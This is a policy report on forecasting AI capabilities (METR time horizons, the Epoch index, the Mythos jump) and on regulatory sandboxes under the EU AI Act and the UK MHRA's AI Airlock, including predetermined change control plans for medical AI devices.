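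METR's estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, whereas the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is less affected because an error that doubles every horizon, for example, doesn't change the growth rate.

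A steady doubling time for AI time horizons need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

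Critics also doubt that the horizon is a good guide to how AI performs on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. METR's own results also support this doubt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. This is a strong criticism of using the chart to forecast when AI will replace employees. It matters less for hacking, because the attacker can easily check whether an attempt has worked.

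### The Epoch index and the Mythos jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI found that its trend also changed, with the best score rising almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and developers' growing use of reinforcement learning.

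In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, a gap equal to about five months of progress. Growth had become either 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast, depending on which earlier model Anthropic chose as the turning point. So few models came after the turning point that it was hard to tell which figure was right.

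Anthropic credited its researchers for the steeper trend but kept the details secret. Outside analysts suspected the cause was an unusually large training run, which would improve one model without speeding up later progress. If AI was instead speeding up Anthropic's research, the trend should last. Another possibility is that Anthropic's index includes internal tests on which its own models do unusually well.

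Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back within a point of the earlier trend line. That is consistent with a one-off jump, but Opus 4.7 was a less capable model and came too soon to have gained much from Mythos's help.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to three times), and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

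Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

Extrapolating from the Mythos jump straight away would have been a mistake. An analyst who assumed in April that the time horizon would now double every month, starting from the 16 hours that METR could reliably measure, would have forecast 2,048 hours by November, after seven doublings. That is about a year of full-time work. METR's figure that month was 27 hours, and the harder tasks cannot account for a gap that large.

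Predictions of a slowdown have not done well either. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argued that time horizons were growing tenfold a year but would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

### Predicting one dangerous ability

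Lawmakers usually worry about particular abilities, such as designing a virus or breaking into a power company's network. These are harder to forecast than an index that combines several tests, because a better result than expected on one test may offset a worse one on another.

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that developers could predict how a larger model's average error on text would fall, but not which skills it would gain. On three-digit addition, for example, versions of GPT-3 with under six billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. Later that year Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them "emergent abilities", which they defined as absent in smaller models and impossible to predict by extrapolating from those models.

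Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in AI ability came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of each token being right rises smoothly from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, while a test that gave credit for each correct token would have shown steady improvement.

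This explains many sudden jumps well, and it gives forecasters something smoother to track. It is less reassuring for a regulator, because real dangers are often all-or-nothing. A single wrong line may be all that prevents attack code from opening a network. A forecaster would still have to know how much steady improvement turns failure into success.

Researchers have since found partial ways to predict such changes. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a small model on a task can reveal an ability that larger models will later have without fine-tuning. In some cases this predicted the change for models with up to four times as much training compute. Bengio and colleagues put the growth in training compute at about 10,000-fold between 2023 and 2030, or nearly fourfold a year, so the warning might come a year ahead.

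A tester may try a few thousand prompts and see no dangerous answer, but millions of users will send far more. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to forecast the risk at that larger scale. They measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each prompt, tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added prompts, and extrapolated to up to a thousand times as many prompts. The method forecasts how a finished model will behave in use, but not what the next model will be able to do.

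Crowds of forecasters seem to have particular trouble predicting capabilities that could be dangerous. In the survey about 2025, the median forecast was close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. This is only one test in one year, but it was the benchmark most closely related to a danger that regulators care about.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that accurate benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability or a trivial one. If a model's score on a virology test rises from 60% to 70%, for instance, an official still cannot tell whether a novice could now make a weapon with its help.

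### From abilities to harm

Correctly forecasting an AI system's abilities is not enough to forecast its harms. Bengio and colleagues conclude that even if benchmark results were easy to predict, the real-world effects of the abilities they measure would remain highly uncertain. A medical system that matches doctors' accuracy in a study often takes another three to five years to reach widespread use, while programmers adopted coding assistants within one to four years.

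In a survey published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about AI and epidemics. Most of the experts expected that AI would not match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. Tests then indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team in April 2025. Because the forecast was about an ability, researchers could show that it was wrong by testing the model.

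The experts also estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached the virologists' level. Nobody can check these estimates in the same way. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% if the true yearly figure is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, even though the higher one is five times as large.

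Governments and companies often have to act before they have firm evidence of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also consider it essential for governments to plan for several rates of progress.

### Setting review dates

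A regulator can make use of a forecast without trusting it very far. One option is to let the doubling time determine when to review a rule:

time until review = doubling time × log₂(growth the rule can tolerate)

Suppose an official writes guidance for AI agents that assumes they can handle two-hour tasks, and thinks it will need rewriting once they can handle 16-hour ones. That is an eightfold increase, or three doublings. She has 21 months if task length doubles every seven months, but less than 11 if it doubles every 3.6 months. She should plan for the shorter period, because forecasters have often underestimated the pace of progress, and leaving outdated guidance in force is worse than spending some staff time on an early review.

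The European Commission reviews the high-risk list yearly, which is not especially frequent by this standard. Between two reviews, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold at the slower rate and tenfold at the faster one. The Commission could also review the list early when a model scores far above the trend, as Mythos Preview did. An evaluator would need to run some older models on each new set of tasks, because otherwise the Commission might mistake a harder test for a slowdown in progress.

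The same formula would be a poor way to tighten duties automatically. Fithian's results imply that one doubling can be a much bigger step than another, and a longer software horizon is little evidence of whether people are becoming dependent on companion chatbots. When the date arrives, officials should only be required to review the duties, using new tests of the abilities they fear and any records of actual harm that exist by then.

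Officials could also ask forecasters for probabilities on specific abilities, such as whether a model will pass a given hacking test within a year, and publish their Brier scores afterwards. After a few dozen questions, officials would have some idea whose forecasts deserve weight. They could also score developers' forecasts of their own models' abilities where the law requires such forecasts.

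## Regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test their products under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. The EU AI Act requires every member state to run a sandbox or share one. Sandboxes let officials watch a real system before it goes on sale, whereas forecasts and scenarios mostly concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. If officials discover a harm during testing, the product is still easy to change, which would ease Collingridge's dilemma.

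### Borrowed from finance

In computing, a sandbox is a sealed-off part of a system where a program can run without damaging the rest. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority borrowed the word for a scheme it opened in 2016. Start-ups with new financial products struggled to get licences because the rules were written for older kinds of business, and without a licence they could not try the products on customers. The authority let some start-ups test their products on a small scale, with safeguards for customers and temporary relief from certain rules.

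Other regulators copied the idea quickly. Markellos and colleagues (2024) counted 199 sandboxes in 92 countries, in fields such as finance, energy and telecommunications. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* cites a count of more than 60 sandboxes related to AI, data and technology by February 2025. Britain has a sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock.

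The best-known evidence that sandboxes work comes from Cornelli and colleagues (2024), who studied the British financial sandbox. The regulator had admitted firms in successive groups, which allowed a comparison between firms that had joined and similar firms that had not. Participants raised 15% more capital after joining, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%, which would take a firm from a 20% chance to 30%. Participants were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

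The result may be fragile. When Hellmann and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the British data with a method that let the effect vary, the overall gain in capital was no longer statistically significant. However, they found that other fast-growing firms in the same line of business raised more money after a firm entered the sandbox. Goo and Heo (2020) compared nine countries that had financial sandboxes with nine that did not, and found more venture capital in the first group. But governments that open sandboxes are probably also trying to attract start-ups in other ways, which could explain the difference.

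None of this is evidence about foresight, because a study of capital raised cannot show whether the regulator found a dangerous product or protected any customers. More funding could be a bad sign if investors mistake a place in the sandbox for official approval. Brown and Piroska (2021) call this "risk-washing", meaning that a regulator makes a product look safer by assessing it only superficially. A more relevant study would count the faults that testing revealed, then compare complaints about the products after release with complaints about similar products that did not go through the sandbox.

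### From application to exit report

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, any provider or prospective provider that meets published criteria may apply to a sandbox, alone or with a deployer. For example, a firm with 30 employees that has built a tool to rank job applicants, a high-risk use under the AI Act, could apply with a recruitment agency. The authority must decide within three months. Small firms pay nothing unless their project causes exceptional costs, while the Commission's draft rules would let authorities charge larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

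The firm and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the project's objectives, conditions, timetable, methods and requirements. Under this plan, the firm might run the ranking tool on 5,000 old applications, compare how it ranks men and women with similar careers, and then let one agency use it on live vacancies. The plan would also have to include protections for the people applying for those vacancies. Because the tool processes personal data, the data-protection authority also takes part.

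ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives the amended text on what happens next. The authority advises the firm on the risks it should look for and on how to meet the Act's requirements. If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm has to reduce it, and the authority can suspend the test or end it if no effective remedy exists. It must tell the AI Office when it does so.

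Article 59 lets some sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose. They may do so only if the system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, transport or public services, and anonymous or synthetic data would not be sufficient. A hospital's diagnostic tool might qualify, but a commercial ranking tool normally would not.

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and what both sides learned. The firm can use the report as evidence that it complies with the Act, and assessors must take it "positively into account". But unlike following a harmonised standard, the report does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The prospect of a faster assessment also matters little to this firm, since most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves. The report would be more useful to the firm in a later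 inspection.

### Fines and damages

A participant that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as data-protection law, if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the project. The firm remains liable for any damage its tests cause to other people. If the ranking tool unlawfully rejects a woman because of a career break, the firm might avoid a fine but still have to compensate her.

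The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports criticism that this liability may deter firms from joining. It may, but removing the liability would be worse, because the applicant would have to bear the loss from an experiment someone else designed. A firm that fears it cannot pay for the harm its test might do has good reason to run a smaller test.

Article 60 also allows tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. These tests suit a firm that wants live data without months of official guidance.

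| | Test in a sandbox | Real-world test outside one |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The authority agrees a plan with the firm | The authority approves the firm's plan; silence for 30 days normally counts as approval |
| Time limit | Whatever suits the project | Six months, extendable by another six |
| People affected | The firm and the authority agree on safeguards | They normally have to give informed consent, under Article 61, and can withdraw |
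| Relief from fines | Yes, if the firm acts in good faith | None |
| Result | An exit report by the authority | The firm reports the outcome to the authority |

A firm testing outside a sandbox must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A recruiter can easily redo a ranking by hand, but it is harder to reverse the effects of a conversation that has already upset someone. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended these tests from Annex III systems to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

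### Sandboxes that waive rules

The AI Act's sandboxes do not suspend its requirements, although authorities may use their discretion in applying them. By contrast, a 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign agreements that temporarily relax state rules for one company, for example by reducing penalties or giving it time to fix a violation. In January 2026 the state announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, after doctors had checked an initial batch. Officials in Utah can therefore learn whether an existing rule is necessary by seeing what happens without it, whereas an EU sandbox can only show how hard it is to comply. But during the experiment, patients in Utah lose a protection that may have existed for a good reason.

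EU governments seem to be becoming more open to waivers in other fields. On 4 December 2026, they agreed common principles for sandboxes in general, which allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The text also calls for procedures to stop tests that fail or could cause harm. It is only a recommendation, but Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) interprets the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

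### A deadline moved to August 2027

EU countries were supposed to open national sandboxes by 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to extend the deadline to 2 August 2027. At the time, only one of the 27 countries had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review.

The Commission must also set common rules for how sandboxes select firms, run projects and end them. Its draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), dates from December 2025 and does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The July amendments added to what the rules must cover, including how sandboxes involve data-protection authorities. Governments have therefore had to hire staff and design procedures without knowing the final requirements.

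The new date leaves little time before the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. If the firm with the ranking tool applies on the day its national sandbox opens, it may wait until 2 November for an answer. A five-month project would then end in early April 2028, so the firm would still be learning how to comply four months after the duties began.

In 2026, lawmakers added another sandbox, which the AI Office may run for the whole EU. It would cover AI systems that the office supervises, mainly those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission's original proposal, in a text published by the Council of the EU, would have had the office set up the sandbox from 2028, but the final law gives no date. Smaller companies get priority, but few of them train general-purpose models, so the priority may have limited effect, and the systems officials could learn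 the most from will mostly come from large developers.

### Twelve systems in Spain

Spain already had a sandbox, which opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Marcelin also cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern, who found that five countries were actively building sandboxes, four had announced plans and 16 had said nothing. With Spain, that makes 26 of the EU's 27 member states, so one is missing from the count.

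The Spanish project tried to turn the Act's broad requirements into steps that a company could follow. The OECD says this helped officials find gaps early and clarify what deployers have to do. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, published guidelines based on the experience, so firms outside the sandbox could benefit too. The guidelines are more useful because the official standards are late. By October 2026, the European Parliament could list only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on providers' quality management.

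Spain's pilot is good evidence that a sandbox can clarify a law, but much weaker evidence that a sandbox can reveal an unexpected harm, since neither Marcelin nor the OECD describes a case in which the pilot did so. The systems were already in the high-risk tier, so lawmakers had identified the danger in their uses before testing began.

### A German pilot without tests

Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, simulated a sandbox in 2025 with the national data-protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. The project lasted seven months, and two medical-device companies took part for about five months. ZEVEDI, a research network in Hesse, helped to evaluate the project and in April 2026 published the final report by the regulator and its partners, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*.

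Neither company tested its AI, because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. The work concerned how the AI Act overlaps with the EU's medical-device and data-protection laws, and each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap. The companies may well have found this valuable, since a design is easy to change on paper, but officials could not observe how either product behaved.

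The German authorities drew several practical lessons:

- A sandbox should check that usable test data exist before it admits a project.
- A product has to be advanced enough to test but unfinished enough to change.
- Companies need written promises of confidentiality before they will share technical details.
- The applicant's legal question should matter to other firms, and should be one that a lawyer could not simply answer.

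Selecting sandbox participants for legal uncertainty is sensible if the aim is to clarify the law, but it works badly if the aim is to find new harms. The maker of a companion chatbot, for instance, has a fairly simple legal position because its main duty is disclosure. It would have had no difficult legal question to bring to a sandbox, although people knew far less about the chatbot's effects than about those of a ranking tool. A sandbox that selects this way may therefore never admit the products whose effects are most uncertain.

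### What officials can see before a market forms

Supporters of sandboxes argue that regulators learn more by watching a system than by reading its documentation. The firm has to hand over test results, incident logs and details of its data, which it would otherwise have little reason to share. Regulators can ask for a different test while the engineers are still working on the system, and they learn about it before thousands of customers depend on it, when Collingridge's dilemma is mildest.

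The clearest example of supervised testing finding a fault comes from Singapore, where the Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used AI with 16 specialist testers. One chatbot handled questions safely in English but leaked confidential information when asked in Mandarin. The company could fix the fault before more customers found it. The testers only had to try a use that the company had not tried, which did not require foreseeing how AI would develop.

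Some evidence suggests that regulators also learn from sandboxes. Alaassar and colleagues (2020) interviewed regulators from five jurisdictions and concluded that working with firms had improved the regulators' understanding of technological risks and of the limits of existing rules. Macrae and Ansell (2024) observed a British sandbox for AI in medical diagnosis and found that it worked partly because officials admitted how much they did not know. Both studies describe what the people involved said and did, but neither compares these regulators' later decisions with those of regulators who had no sandbox.

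### What a small test misses

A sandbox test can miss rare harms even when officials run it properly. Suppose a companion chatbot contributes to a serious crisis for one user in 10,000 over six months. A six-month test with 500 users has about a 5% chance of including even one case (1 − 0.9999^500), so the officials would probably see nothing. If the company then sells the chatbot to two million people, it can expect 200 cases in the next six months.

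Testers in a sandbox could look for milder, more common signs of dependence, such as users losing sleep or no longer seeing friends. That would help considerably, but they would only know to ask about sleep if someone had suspected dependence before the test began. The test would then be useful for confirming a suspicion that came from outside the sandbox.

Other harms do not exist in a small test. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Suppose a ranking tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants with career gaps. If ten employers use ten different tools whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject such an applicant is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If all ten use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in five.

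A sandbox that tests the tool with one employer would record the same 20% error rate however many employers later buy it, and nobody knows that number in advance. Testing a single agent would likewise miss bad behavior that appears only when it deals with thousands of other agents. An authority could simulate a larger market, but the result would depend on its assumptions about who will use the product and how.

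Products also keep changing after the tests end. A firm may replace the model inside its tool a month after the exit report, which then describes a system no longer in use. Over a three-month wait for a decision and five months of testing, the length of software task that leading AI can complete would grow nearly fivefold at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. This matters a good deal for a tool built on whichever model is newest, but little for a narrow tool that stays the same.

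Finally, participation is voluntary. Firms that apply are probably more careful than average, and the maker of a "nudification" app will not apply. Even a sandbox that examined every participant perfectly would therefore make the market look safer to officials than it is. Officials could correct for this by buying and testing other firms' products, as in ordinary market inspection, but only once those products are on sale.

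### Capture

Close cooperation carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without corruption, officials may gradually adopt a firm's view of which risks are real if its engineers are the only people involved who understand the system. An official who has spent months helping a firm improve its product may also find it hard to conclude that the firm should not sell it.

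Governments have a reason to be lenient because each wants to attract promising companies to its country. Firms may choose the easiest sandbox, a practice known as "sandbox shopping". The Act makes this more tempting because participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. Common entry and exit rules should limit the problem, which is one reason the delay to the Commission's rules matters.

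Outsiders will have difficulty checking what happens in a sandbox. An exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority explicitly agree, and even the Commission needs the firm's agreement to read it. Firms have good reason to share reports on products that did well and to withhold reports on products that behaved alarmingly, which are the ones other regulators most need. The authority's yearly public report partly makes up for this because it must cover incidents and lessons, but the first report on a sandbox that opens in August 2027 is not due until August 2028.

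Firms would not apply if rivals could read their technical plans, so confidentiality is hard to give up. The German authorities recommend attaching a summary without trade secrets to each exit report, which would be a reasonable compromise. They could not work out how to use what they learned from one company to advise its competitors fairly. They also did not settle how lessons should reach lawmakers, who often work several levels of government above the officials who supervise products.

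### Putting learning first

Ruschemeier (2025) observes that people usually judge sandboxes by whether they promote innovation. The AI Act fits this pattern, placing sandboxes in a chapter on support for innovation. It gives them five aims, most of which concern helping firms comply and reach the market, and one of which is "evidence-based regulatory learning". Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, has opposed running a sandbox, arguing that promoting innovation is not its job.

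Some scholars propose reversing the priority, so that a sandbox exists mainly to teach regulators and any boost to innovation is a secondary benefit. One argument is that nobody knows how to produce innovation reliably, whereas an authority can at least design a test to answer a question. Brazil and Thailand use sandboxes partly to learn what AI rules they might need.

The change would affect which applicants an authority admits. An authority that wanted to help business would choose promising start-ups, while one that wanted to learn might choose a companion chatbot whose legal position is clear but whose effects are unknown. An authority that wanted to learn might also admit large companies, because their products reach more people. The German authorities accept that learning may require bigger and more experienced participants, even though the Act favours small ones.

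Firms would then have less reason to join. Officials in South Korea have found that very strict safeguards put off small firms in particular, and the prospect of being used as a teaching example may also put firms off. Andrade and Zarra (2022) found that the AI firms they surveyed were most interested in testing under realistic conditions, so an authority could attract some by offering good test data and facilities. Israel pays grants to participants, which is another way to attract firms whose products officials want to examine, and not only firms that want the exposure.

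An authority that put learning first would also count the harms that nobody predicted. Before each project, the firm and the officials could separately list the harms they expected and seal the lists. Afterwards, the authority would publish, without naming the firm, how many harms the test revealed that were on neither list. If the total remained zero after 50 projects, the sandbox might still be a good advice service for small companies, but governments should stop relying on it to find dangers that nobody has thought of. The recommendation of 4 December encourages EU countries to write joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes, and that guidance could include this measure.

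## The UK medical-device sandbox and changes approved in advance

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has used its sandbox, the AI Airlock, partly to work out how to regulate products that keep changing after their tests end. One remedy it has examined is the predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes to a product, with tests for each, that a regulator approves in advance. The manufacturer predicts how its product will develop and can then make only the listed changes without a new application.

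### Rules for devices that stay the same

Software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device in Britain. Riskier devices need a certificate from an Approved Body, an organisation the MHRA authorises to assess them. Manufacturers of the least risky devices (Class I) usually declare for themselves that they comply.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains that officials developed many medical-device rules with static, predictable devices in mind. Unlike a hip implant, which stays the same after surgery, a language model may summarise the same patient's records differently each time, and its manufacturer may want to update it every month.

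A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved device may have to return to the Approved Body, but it is often unclear whether a change to AI software is significant. The guidance that applies in Great Britain is old, and many manufacturers consult newer EU guidance instead. The rules on post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a device after sale, mostly rely on identifiable incidents, which a model that slowly gets worse may never produce.

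### How the Airlock chose its products

The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and covered four products. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, companies paid no fee but had to fund their own tests and were expected to finish within six months. The pilot left three problems unresolved, and the MHRA focused Phase 2 on them.

In the summer of 2025, 51 organisations applied for Phase 2. About three-quarters were small or very small companies, and only 14% of the products were already on sale. The MHRA interviewed a shortlist and chose seven candidates as a portfolio, so that it could study each regulatory problem in several products. This approach is close to the learning-first sandbox that some scholars recommend.

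| Theme | Product | What it does | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of intended purpose and validation | TORTUS | Drafts notes from medical consultations | Software tests and workshop |
| | Nu and Aegis, by Numan | Advise and monitor people who are losing weight | Workshop |
| Performance evaluation | PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses images of bowel tissue for cancer | Software tests and workshop |
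| | Octopath | Analyses tissue images for several cancers | Workshop |
| Change plans and post-market surveillance | Safe Summarisation, by NHS England | Drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital | Software tests and workshop |
| | DeepX AI | Helps pharmacies decide which skin lesions need attention | Workshop |
| | Eye2Gene | Helps identify inherited eye diseases from scans | Workshop |

Even the "real-world" tests used old or synthetic data, and the products were not used in decisions about patients, so the Airlock could test how the software behaved but not whether it harmed anyone. Its technical experts thought six to 12 months of testing would have been more suitable than the roughly five months available.

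### A note-taker that exceeded its purpose

TORTUS makes a tool that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a written note. The company wanted to know when such a tool begins to influence the diagnosis rather than just record the conversation. Without active safeguards, about 39% of real-world notes showed signs of content outside the tool's intended purpose, and with safeguards about 20% did. The language model sometimes added such content without being programmed to.

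One safeguard, the Shell, removed invented content effectively in both virtual and real-world tests. Another, the Context Guardrail, was meant to stop people manipulating the model through their instructions. It significantly reduced out-of-scope content in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in the real-world ones, because ordinary users were not trying to manipulate the model. This result is hard to reconcile with the fall from 39% to 20%, unless the Shell or another control caused most of that fall. Experts advising the MHRA warned that manufacturers may prepare for artificial attacks and miss the variety of normal use.

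TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in the real-world tests, or roughly one error in 90. Workshop participants worried that doctors would check such a reliable tool less carefully over time. That could make the tool more dangerous even if its software stayed the same. The MHRA recommended that manufacturers monitor whether human oversight still works, and participants suggested tracking how long doctors spend on a note and how much they edit it.

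Numan's weight-loss products raised the same question about purpose. Participants were comfortable treating general diet advice as a wellness feature, but changed their minds when the product stored a patient's test results over time and interpreted them for that patient. No single feature turned it into a medical device, so a manufacturer that reviews each addition separately could miss the change.

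The MHRA recommended treating intended purpose as an obligation throughout a product's life, which manufacturers demonstrate with example outputs and monitoring as well as disclaimers. But its existing rules still depend heavily on the stated purpose. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports recent MHRA guidance that some note-taking tools are not medical devices if their makers intend them only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Tools whose notes sometimes go beyond their stated purpose could therefore stay outside device regulation until somebody notices.

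### A cancer test that got better

Panakeia compared two versions of its product, PANProfiler. The newer version used better-checked data and an improved model, and it performed better, but its purpose, decision logic and risk class were the same. The company concluded that existing rules could accommodate the update, but clearer guidance would have greatly reduced its uncertainty. Without it, manufacturers might delay an improvement by cautiously resubmitting the whole product, or carelessly release a change that deserved scrutiny.

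It can also be hard to show that a medical AI has improved. Octopath's tool detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and molecular staining suggested that a high proportion of its detections were real. Suppose pathologists mark 75 cells on a slide, the tool marks the same 75 plus 24 more, and all 99 really are dividing. A test that treats the pathologists' answers as the truth would count the extra 24 as errors and give the tool a precision of only 76% (75 of 99).

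The MHRA recommended guidance with worked examples on choosing performance measures for AI diagnostics, and asked manufacturers to justify their choices based on the product's clinical role. Agreeing on a measure matters more for a change plan than for an ordinary assessment, because the measure will later be used to decide whether an update can go ahead.

### What a change plan contains

National regulators coordinate their rules through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes three parts of these plans: a description of the changes, a change plan that sets out the tests and how the company will release the update, and an assessment of the likely effects.

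Take a tool that finds wrist fractures on adults' X-rays. Its maker trained it on images from two models of scanner, and hospitals are starting to buy two newer models whose images have different contrast. The company expects to retrain the tool, so it writes a plan:

- **The planned change.** The company may retrain the tool on images from the two named scanners. The tool will still look only for wrist fractures in adults, and every hospital will get the same version.
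- **The test protocol.** For each new scanner, the company will collect 400 images with fractures and 400 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists will agree on the correct answers beforehand.
- **The performance limits.** The tool must find at least 90% of fractures on each new scanner, after allowing for chance, and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy wrists. On the old scanners, its detection rate may be at most one percentage point below that of the version originally approved.

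The plan also has to specify how to allow for chance. One common method uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval:

lower limit = p − 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of fractures the tool found and n is the number of fracture images. If the tool finds 372 of 400, p is 93% and the lower limit is 90.5%, so it passes. If the company tests only 100 fracture images and the tool finds 93, the lower limit is 88% and it fails. Fixing the sample size in advance also stops the company from adding images until the tool passes.

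A very large test creates the opposite problem. With 100,000 fracture images for each version, a fall from 93% to 92.5% would be statistically clear but might make little difference to patients. The MHRA therefore wants manufacturers to justify their limits on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

The assessment of effects covers the planned changes individually and together. This is why the limit for old scanners is relative to the originally approved version. If each update could instead be one percentage point worse than the previous one, five updates could lower the detection rate from 93% to 88% even though each passed.

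| Event | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The retrained tool meets every limit | Releases it without a new application, tells users and keeps the results |
| It misses a limit | Records the failure and leaves the old version in use |
| Hospitals buy a scanner model the plan does not name | Seeks approval for the change or for a revised plan |
| The company wants the tool to read children's X-rays | Seeks a new approval, because the intended purpose has changed |
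| A released update performs badly in hospitals | Returns to the earlier version where possible and follows the surveillance and incident rules |

According to IMDRF, some countries may allow minor revisions to a plan without a new approval, but most revisions will probably need one. Without that requirement, a company could fail its own test and then lower the pass mark.

### The American, British and European versions

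The United States has gone furthest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted change plans for some time before Congress explicitly authorised this in 2022, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The agency published its final guidance on AI devices in December 2024 and issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) the following August. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can include the plan in its original marketing application and later make the authorised changes without submitting a new one. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance covers all three main routes to the American market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

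Britain published draft regulations in May 2026 that would give change plans a legal basis. The MHRA notes that they would apply only to products that an Approved Body oversees, which excludes Class I devices and general diagnostic products such as PANProfiler. The plan's main benefit is to avoid repeated reviews, which these products do not face anyway, but the exclusion also means that their makers need not commit to limits in advance. According to HTN, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, found that manufacturers declare many AI devices to be Class I and that some may need more oversight.

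Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a similar provision for changes approved in advance. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial when the provider specified them at the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act also defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change, so a fracture tool that engineers retrain in their own offices should not need a new assessment either, if the retraining was planned.

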